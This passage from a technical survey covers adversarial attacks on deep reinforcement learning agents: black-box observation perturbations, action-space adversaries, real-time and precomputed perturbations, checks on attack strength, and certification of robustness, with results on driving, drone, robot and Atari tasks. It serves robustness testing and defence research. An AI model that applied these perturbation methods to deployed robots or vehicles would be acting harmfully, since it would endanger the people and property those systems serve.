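c( f(s, π̂(ŝ)) )

The surrogate turns the false observation into an action, the dynamics model predicts where that action leads from the true state s, and the score rates the result. The attacker computes the whole gradient from its own networks.

Fan and colleagues tested three values of ε on each of five simulated driving and flying tasks. The table gives the average safety cost, which is the number of steps per episode that break the safety rule, over 50 episodes at the largest ε.

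| Task | ε | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive | 0.007 | 0.01 | 11.93 |
| CarCircle | 0.20 | 1.14 | 124.80 |
| CarRun | 0.20 | 0.10 | 256.62 |
| DroneRun | 0.20 | 0.00 | 256.14 |
| DroneCircle | 0.05 | 0.16 | 54.82 |

The attack did more harm than random perturbations in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and ε. In 7 of those 12, it also did more harm than two attacks that used the victim's own critics. It did less harm than random perturbations at the smallest ε on CarRun and at the two smallest values on DroneRun.

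The recordings do not have to come from the victim. When Fan and colleagues used another agent's recordings of the same task, the new safety cost was a median of 1.03 times the original. On CarRun, switching to another agent's recordings made a failed attack succeed, raising the safety cost at ε = 0.10 from 4.9 to 102.4.

They also attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track at ε = 0.1, and drove it off the track in 17 of 19 runs. Two simpler attacks that used the same surrogate, but only tried to change its action as much as possible, succeeded in 10 of 25 runs, so the danger score helped considerably. With the victim's gradients, the attack succeeded in all five runs.

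These results suggest that black-box testing does not require a trained adversary. The attacker uses optimisation to produce every perturbation. It does train a policy, but only to perform the task, and for 12,000 steps instead of millions.

Fan and colleagues did not compare their attack with an adversary trained to raise the safety cost, so it is unclear which would do more harm. Their attack also predicts only one step ahead. Most of the evidence comes from attacks on short lists of measurements. On the robot, they altered a 130-number encoding of the camera image and motion readings instead of the image itself. A dynamics model that predicts whole images would be harder to learn from 20 episodes.

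The table compares what each black-box method requires. The Atari figures assume that the attacker alters a single frame.

| Method | Simulator for preparation | Preparation | Computation per attacked step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate agent | Yes | About as many steps as the victim's training | One gradient pass through the surrogate |
| Imitator | No | About 5.3 million recorded steps | One gradient pass through the imitator |
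| Finite differences, Atari | No | None | 14,112 queries, or about 1,200 to 6,100 with sampling |
| Genetic search, Atari | No | None | Up to 400 queries |
| Demonstration-guided | Yes | 20 recorded episodes and 12,000 simulator steps | 25 gradient passes through three small networks |
| SA-RL | Yes | Millions of steps with the victim | One forward pass through the adversary |

A tester without a simulator can still attack the current step, but has no practical way to train an SA-RL adversary or a PA-AD director to plan ahead.

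### Altering actions instead of observations

Some testers can access the victim's outputs but not its inputs. *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2020) trains an adversary that perturbs the victim's actions before they reach the environment. The victim drives to a goal in a simulated navigation task, and the adversary tries to steer it to a different goal. The victim and the adversary each train with PPO for 5 million steps.

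The adversary outputs one number per motor command, so its output stays low-dimensional even if the robot uses a camera. It is similar to PA-AD's director, but it needs no actor because it changes the action directly.

The adversary's input can also be small. One version received the victim's observation, the victim's action and the distance to the adversary's goal. Another received only the action and the distance, and it did better. When the victim's and adversary's goals were at least 1.0 apart, the version with less information brought the victim to the adversary's goal 11.3 times per episode in the first task, compared with 5.9 times for the other version. In the second task, the figures were 5.2 and 1.5. Results varied widely between training runs. In the first task, four of the five adversaries with less information learned well, compared with two of the five with more.

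Lee and colleagues also compare learning with optimisation. A learned attack needs only the victim's inputs and outputs, and can pursue a goal that the victim's network holds no information about. But it takes more training time and computing power before the test, and they expect that the tester would have to retrain the adversary after any major change to the victim. They say that optimisation needs little computation during the attack, but often requires the victim's parameters and does not easily handle new goals.

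Later work has weakened both objections to optimisation. Qiaoben and colleagues' two-stage attack takes its goal from a separately trained policy, and Fan and colleagues' attack does not need the victim's parameters.

Testing with an action attack doesn't show how the victim would cope with false observations, because the victim still receives the true state after each altered action and can try to correct the error at the next step.

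### How much computation fits between two frames

The tester can pause a simulator while computing an attack, so a slow attack only makes the test longer. A time limit matters when the victim is a physical machine, or when the tester wants to know whether an outsider could attack the victim during operation.

*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul, Marchal and colleagues, 2021) reports how long attacks take on one graphics card. Atari games show 60 frames a second, or one every 16.7 milliseconds. The time available in the table is this interval minus the victim's response time. The fourth column is the time available divided by the time FGSM takes, which estimates how many gradient steps would fit.

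| Victim | Time available | FGSM | Gradient steps that fit | Adding a precomputed perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, DQN | 16.3 ms | 1.3 ms | 12 | 0.027 ms |
| Pong, PPO or A2C | 15.7 ms | 2.1 ms | 7 | 0.027 ms |
| Walker2d, PPO | 7.9 ms | 0.31 ms | 25 | 0.029 ms |
| Humanoid, PPO | 7.9 ms | 0.35 ms | 22 | 0.024 ms |

FGSM fits easily in every case. Tekgul and colleagues did not time PGD, but by this estimate ten steps would fit in three of the four rows and exceed the limit in the fourth, for the PPO and A2C agents in Pong. *ROOM* (2022), which is about real-time attacks on neural networks in general, describes PGD as too slow for real-time systems. For the small networks in these tests, whether PGD is too slow depends on the victim and the number of iterations. Larger networks would leave less time for the attack, and thousands of queries per frame would not fit.

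A trained adversary needs one forward pass per step, which should take about a third as long as FGSM if its network is the same size as the victim's. Xiao and colleagues trained such a network for TORCS, where it did more damage than FGSM at ε = 0.05 and 0.1. Their victim takes images as input, but they trained the adversary with the victim's gradients, as Tretschk and colleagues did in their Pong experiment. Speed during the attack is a better reason to train an adversary than saving total computation, but only if FGSM is too weak and PGD too slow.

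Besides limited time, an attacker during operation may have limited access to the agent's input. An Atari agent acts on a stack of four frames, the incoming one and the last three, which it keeps in memory. Ordinary FGSM alters all four, which an outsider who can change only the incoming frame cannot do. Developers testing their own agents can, but the result may overstate what such an outsider could achieve.

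### Perturbations computed in advance

The fastest option is to compute one perturbation before the test and add it to every observation. In *Manipulating Neural Policies with Adversarial Observations*, Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin found that their attack remained effective when they reduced it to a constant perturbation.

Tekgul and colleagues compute a single perturbation from one recorded episode. They keep the states in which the victim's action matters most, judged by how much its Q-values differ. They go through these states one by one. If the current perturbation doesn't change the victim's action, they add the smallest change that does and clip the result to the size limit. They stop when the perturbation changes the action in 95% of the states. A simpler version averages the gradients over several recorded states and, like FGSM, takes the sign. For Pong, the first method took 11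 to 138 seconds and the simpler one 5 to 7.

Schott and colleagues describe reusable perturbations as needing little computation but being less effective than ones computed for each observation. That was broadly true for Tekgul and colleagues' undefended Atari agents, where FGSM was the strongest attack overall. The order could change when agents were defended. The table gives average returns in Pong over ten episodes.

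| DQN agent | ε | FGSM | Perturbation built from action changes | Perturbation from averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.01 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| SA-DQN | 0.01 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| SA-DQN | 0.02 | −14.6 | −20.6 | −21.0 |
| Visual Foresight | 0.01 | 21.0 | 0.7 | −21.0 |

Visual Foresight is a defence that predicts the current frame from earlier ones and uses the prediction if it detects an attack. FGSM did not cost the agent a single point, while the averaged-gradient perturbation made it lose every one. The gap for SA-DQN at ε = 0.02 is only about two standard errors. Even so, reusable perturbations take so little computation that a tester should try them without a time limit too. (These limits are generous: 0.01 is 50 times what Sun and colleagues allowed in Pong.)

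A constant perturbation cannot steer the victim towards different mistakes at different times, so *CopyCAT* (Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin, 2020) computes one perturbation per action. For each action a, it uses 10,000 recorded observations to find the perturbation δₐ that maximises the average of log π(a | s + δₐ) within the limit, with a penalty on its size. During the attack, a separate target policy chooses an action at each step, and the attacker adds the matching perturbation to the newest frame.

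If the target policy has learned to lose, this becomes a version of the two-stage attack that needs no gradients while the victim is running. However, the attack has to be highly accurate to reproduce the intended behaviour. In one test, the victim took the target action about 85% of the time, but its return never reached that of the target policy.

Reusing perturbations remains common in robotics. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, a 2025 paper on robots trained to imitate demonstrations, adds universal perturbations to two camera views at ε = 0.0625.

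Reusing one perturbation across frames also makes finite differences practical on images. Xiao and colleagues estimate the gradient on a few early frames, choosing those where the victim's Q-values vary most, and apply the resulting perturbation to the rest of the episode. In Pong, two of the first ten frames were enough for a strong attack. That takes about 28,000 queries, compared with 14 million for a new estimate at every step of a 1,000-step episode.

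## Telling a failed attack from a robust agent

The return under an attack is only an upper bound on the worst-case return, so a victim that keeps most of its return may be robust, or the adversary may have failed to train. For example, SA-RL's Atari adversaries did about as much damage as random noise to agents that a single-gradient-step attack could severely degrade.

It is easy to mistake a failed attack for robustness when an agent was trained to be robust, because the tester expects it to do well. Sun and colleagues attacked several such agents with PA-AD, their hybrid attack. These included agents trained with RADIAL (Oikarinen and colleagues, 2020), which adds a loss based on bounds on the network's outputs. All the Atari attacks used 30 steps of PGD, and each figure is an average over 50 episodes.

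| Task and victim | ε | No attack | Random noise | SA-RL (Ant) or MinBest (Atari) | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, SA-PPO | 0.15 | 4,292 | 4,986 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| Ant, ATLA | 0.15 | 5,359 | 5,366 | 3,765 | 220 |
| RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN | 3/255 | 39,102 | 23,766 | 9,808 | 1,366 |
| RoadRunner, RADIAL-A3C | 3/255 | 30,854 | 30,690 | 30,198 | 29,768 |
| BankHeist, SA-DQN | 1/255 | 1,237 | 1,236 | 1,235 | 1,237 |

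A tester who ran only the SA-RL attack would have reported that the ATLA agent keeps 70% of its return on Ant, but the agent kept 4% under PA-AD.

The SA-DQN agent's return on BankHeist stayed between 1,233 and 1,237 under noise and all five attacks. Zhang and colleagues also proved that 98.4% of their BankHeist agent's actions could not be changed by any perturbation within the limit, and this evidence does not depend on the strength of any attack. The RADIAL-A3C agent on RoadRunner looks almost as robust, but Sun and colleagues give no such figure for it, so the only evidence of its robustness comes from the attacks.

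### What certification proves

A simple method of certifying that no permitted perturbation would change the victim's action follows the range of possible values through the network:

1. Each input can lie anywhere within ε of its true value.
2. A weighted sum of the inputs can therefore move by up to ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) in either direction.
3. If the neuron replaces negative values with zero, the method does the same to both ends of the range.
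4. The next layer starts from these ranges, and the calculation continues to the output.
5. The action is certified if its lowest possible Q-value is above the highest possible Q-value of every other action.

The ranges can be wider than any real perturbation could cause. Suppose the inputs are 0.5 and 0.2, and ε is 0.1. One neuron adds the inputs and gets 0.7, with a range of 0.5 to 0.9. Another subtracts the second input from the first and gets 0.3, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. The preferred action's lead is the first neuron minus the second, minus 0.1, which is 0.3 without an attack. The ranges allow the lead to fall to 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.1 = −0.1, so the method cannot certify the action. But a lead of −0.1 would require the first input to be 0.4 for one neuron and 0.6 for the other. The lowest lead that a real perturbation can cause is 0.1, so the action is safe.

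Zhang and colleagues use convex relaxation, which gives a tighter bound, and train the agent to keep that bound small. When they trained a Pong agent with PGD instead, they could not certify any of its actions, but it still scored 21 under a ten-step PGD attack. A low certification rate therefore does not show that an agent is vulnerable to attack.

A high rate is much more informative. If every action in an episode is certified, no attack within the limit can change the course of that episode, so its return is certified too. Zhang and colleagues certified every action in their Pong and Freeway episodes. The BankHeist rate leaves about 16 in every 1,000 actions uncertified. Changing one of them could lead the agent into states that the recorded episodes did not cover, where the rate may be lower.

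Zhang and colleagues found that PGD did no damage to their RoadRunner agent, although they had certified only 47.5% of its actions. Sun and colleagues later attacked the released agent with PA-AD and reduced its return from 46,440 to 38,652, so the uncertified actions had left the agent vulnerable to a better attack.

### Six checks on the attack

When certification isn't feasible, the tester has to check the attack itself. In the table, "established" means published evaluations already use the check, and "inferred" means the check follows from their results or theory.

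| Check | Fault it can reveal | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with random noise of the same size | The attack finds no useful direction | Established |
| Raise ε until the return collapses | The attack misses stronger perturbations, or they never reach the network | Sweeps over ε are established; using them to judge the attack is inferred |
| Add PGD iterations and restarts | The search stops too early or in a poor place | Iterations established, restarts inferred |
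| Inspect the adversary's learning curve and several seeds | The adversary learned nothing, had not finished, or had an unlucky run | Established |
| Try the adversary on a small task with a known worst case | The code or settings are wrong | Established |
| Run one attack of each kind and report the lowest return | The attack pursues the wrong objective for this victim | Established |

Random noise is a permitted attack, so any attack that leaves a clearly higher return than noise has failed. In the RoadRunner test at ε = 3/255, noise reduced the RADIAL-DQN agent's return to 23,766, while MinQ left it at 39,866 and MinBest with momentum at 35,598. A tester could have seen that both attacks failed without running PA-AD. If neither noise nor the attack does harm, the comparison is uninformative and the tester needs a larger ε.

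As ε grows, the true worst-case return can only fall or stay the same. When Sun and colleagues raised ε from 1/255 to 3/255 for the same agent, its return fell from 38,214 to 1,366 under PA-AD but only from 40,572 to 39,866 under MinQ.

Venkatesh and colleagues report an even clearer warning sign in CartPole, where the highest possible return is 500. Their attacker could shift the pole's measured angle and angular velocity by −ε, 0 or ε each, which gives nine combinations. One attack tried all nine at every step and used the one that caused the action with the lowest Q-value. The other kept one combination for the whole episode, and the table shows the returns for the most harmful of the nine. The returns are averages for two ordinary DQN agents over 20 episodes each.

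| ε | Best combination at each step | One constant combination |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 141 | 330 |
| 0.05 | 488 | 51 |
| 0.10 | 500 | 11 |
| 0.15 | 371 | 17 |
| 0.20 | 15 | 33 |

Under the step-by-step attack, the return rose from 141 to 500 as ε grew fourfold. The search tried all nine options, so a better optimiser would not have found a stronger attack among them. The problem is the objective, which depends only on the current step's Q-values, whereas a constant error keeps pushing the agent in the same direction.

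At a large enough ε, almost any victim should fail. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, an attacker with ε = 1 can replace the whole image. If the return still does not collapse, the perturbation may not be reaching the network, or the attack may have no usable gradient. Otherwise, the victim may be ignoring its observations, like the coin-tossing policy in the three-state example.

A tester using PGD should first check that it takes enough steps to cross the box from one side to the other, which requires 2ε/α steps of size α. Sun and colleagues used 30 steps of ε/10, more than the 20 needed. Zhang and colleagues raised the number of iterations from 10 to 50 against their most robust Atari agents and found no further loss. With restarts, the tester runs PGD from several random points in the box and keeps the result with the highest harm score, which protects against a poor starting point.

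Running an attack for more iterations does not correct a poor objective. In another test by Venkatesh and colleagues, an agent moved around a square, observing only its two coordinates, and had to find gold while avoiding bombs. Ten-step PGD left an ordinary DQN agent's average return at 4.06, compared with 4.08 without an attack. A search over 32 perturbations, each scored by the Q-value of the action it caused, reduced the return to −20.75. PGD minimised the Q-value of the preferred action at the false position, which need not change the agent's choice because the other Q-values may fall too.

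With a trained adversary, the learning curve shows whether the victim's return ever fell during training. If the return is still falling at the end, the adversary needs more training, but if it never drops below the unattacked level, the settings or the reward need to change. Venkatesh and colleagues call a test "vacuous" if the adversary never ended an episode during training, and they don't count it as evidence of robustness. In CartPole, this happened with four of the five agents they had trained to be cautious. The adversary's reward was the same at every step until the pole fell, so without a fall it had nothing to learn from.

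They then rewarded the adversary for tilting the pole and moving the cart off centre. The original adversary had left the fifth agent's return at 500, but the new one reduced it to 100. The new adversary's tests were still vacuous for two agents, so the five agents' average return of 420 overstates the robustness that the tests established.

Running the attack on a small task can expose errors in the code, such as a reward with the wrong sign. If the tester knows the task's dynamics, they can compute the exact worst case by applying the equation for V(s) repeatedly, then compare it with the adversary's result. Sun and colleagues made a simpler comparison in MountainCar, whose minimum return is known. PA-AD nearly reached that minimum, but SA-RL did not. An adversary that passes this check may still fail on images, where training is much harder.

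No single kind of attack is always strongest. PA-AD was the most damaging attack on most of Sun and colleagues' robust MuJoCo agents, but on Hopper it left their PA-ATLA agent with a return of 2,521, while SA-RL reduced it to 1,529. A reasonable set of attacks for testing robustness includes a per-step attack, a trained adversary, a hybrid of the two and, if the observations have few dimensions, a gradient-free search.

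### Training new attackers against a frozen agent

In a November 2026 paper, Venkatesh and colleagues apply several of these checks to a defence called belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning. The agent keeps a belief, which is the set of all states it could be in, given what it has seen and done. For each action, it finds the lowest Q-value over this set, and it picks the action for which this value is highest. Venkatesh and colleagues wanted to know whether the protection comes from this rule or from the way the agent learns its Q-values.

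The main test uses a 5 by 5 grid. The agent loses 1 point per step, gains 10 for reaching gold and loses 10 for hitting a bomb. Gold and bombs both end the episode. Episodes otherwise stop after 1,000 steps, so the lowest possible return is about −1,000. The attacker can report the agent's true cell or a neighbouring one.

The experiment used frozen agents and 21 DQN attackers, each trained for 200,000 steps, or 4.2 million steps in total. Each set-up had three attackers because the results varied widely. For the ordinary agent, the average returns under its three attackers had a standard deviation of 158. All the attackers were then run against 500 agents of each type, and the lowest average return was recorded for each agent, including its return without an attack.

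Fifteen attackers saw only the true cell, while the other six also saw the agent's belief. The pessimistic agents' average return was −159 under the attackers trained against their rule without seeing the belief, and −435 under those that saw it. Testing with only the less informed attackers would have greatly overstated the agents' robustness. This fits the theory behind SA-RL, whose guarantee that an optimal adversary needs only the current state applies only to victims without memory.

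Switching to the cautious rule raised the lowest return for 89.6% of the agents with pessimistically learned Q-values. But the protection was limited, with an average lowest return of −744, compared with −969 for ordinary agents. The rule also made the agents so cautious that they averaged −687 without an attack.

Of the 500 pessimistic agents, 268 had a lower return without an attack than under any of the 21 attackers. Every attacker could have matched that lower return by always reporting the true cell, so none was optimal against those agents. One likely reason is that the attackers were trained against only three agents per rule and then reused on all 500. Even the lowest of an agent's 22 returns, counting the one without an attack, is therefore only an upper limit on its return under an optimal attack.

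This kind of evaluation needs little training on small problems. In CartPole, each attacker trained for 40,000 steps, or 8% of the ordinary agent's 500,000. But no attacker had to perturb more than CartPole's four numbers per observation, so the results do not show that the approach would work on images.

For agents without memory, a program could compute the exact worst case on the grid without training an attacker. It would work backwards from the 1,000-step limit, checking at most five reported positions for each of the 25 cells at each number of steps remaining. That makes at most 125,000 evaluations, fewer than the steps used to train a single attacker.

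### Certified lower bounds on the return

An agent's worst-case return is at most its return under any known attack and at least its certified lower bound, provided both apply to the same agent and the same set of perturbations. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, September 2026) computes such lower bounds for agents that add random noise to their observations.

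The noise is what makes a guarantee possible. If the agent adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, a small perturbation only slightly shifts the distribution of what its network receives. For a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε, the total variation distance between the original and shifted distributions is

2Φ(ε / 2σ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The average return cannot fall by more than this distance times the range of possible returns. The table applies this simple bound to an invented agent with returns between 0 and 1 and an average of 0.9 without an attack.

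| ε / σ | Total variation distance | Guaranteed average return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0 |

More noise strengthens the guarantee at a given ε, but it can also make the agent play worse. Li and colleagues get a tighter bound by solving a small optimisation problem that uses the whole distribution of sampled returns. They can also give bad episodes extra weight by replacing the average return with

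(1/β) log E[exp(β × return)]

where E is the average over episodes and β is negative. The further β is below zero, the more the bad episodes count.

The method needs no adversary or gradients, but it needs many episodes because its bound is calculated from sampled returns and holds with 99% confidence. Under the paper's formula, the margin for sampling error is 5.1% of the range of the averaged quantity with 1,000 episodes and 1.6% with 10,000. The paper does not report how many episodes were run or how long the calculation took.

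They tested the method on CartPole, on Lunar Lander, which has eight numbers per observation, and on a maintenance problem with a single number, the wear on a machine. Training agents to avoid risk generally raised the certified bound, up to a point. On Lunar Lander, the bound on the average return improved as they lowered the training value of β from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. The maintenance problem suggests that caution helps because the agent repairs the machine earlier, so a false reading is less likely to change its decision, but an agent that is too cautious pays for needless repairs.

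These guarantees are hard to compare with the attack results in earlier sections. They apply to the agent with added noise, so a developer would have to deploy it in that form. The perturbation limit also covers the whole episode rather than each observation. The calculation assumes the adversary uses the entire limit on the first observation, an approach Li and colleagues take from earlier work on certification.

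A small limit on each observation adds up to a large one over the episode. Changing all eight Lunar Lander readings by 0.01 at each of 300 steps gives a total ℓ2 length of 0.49. That is almost ten times the σ of 0.05 that Li and colleagues used for this task, so the bound would guarantee practically nothing.
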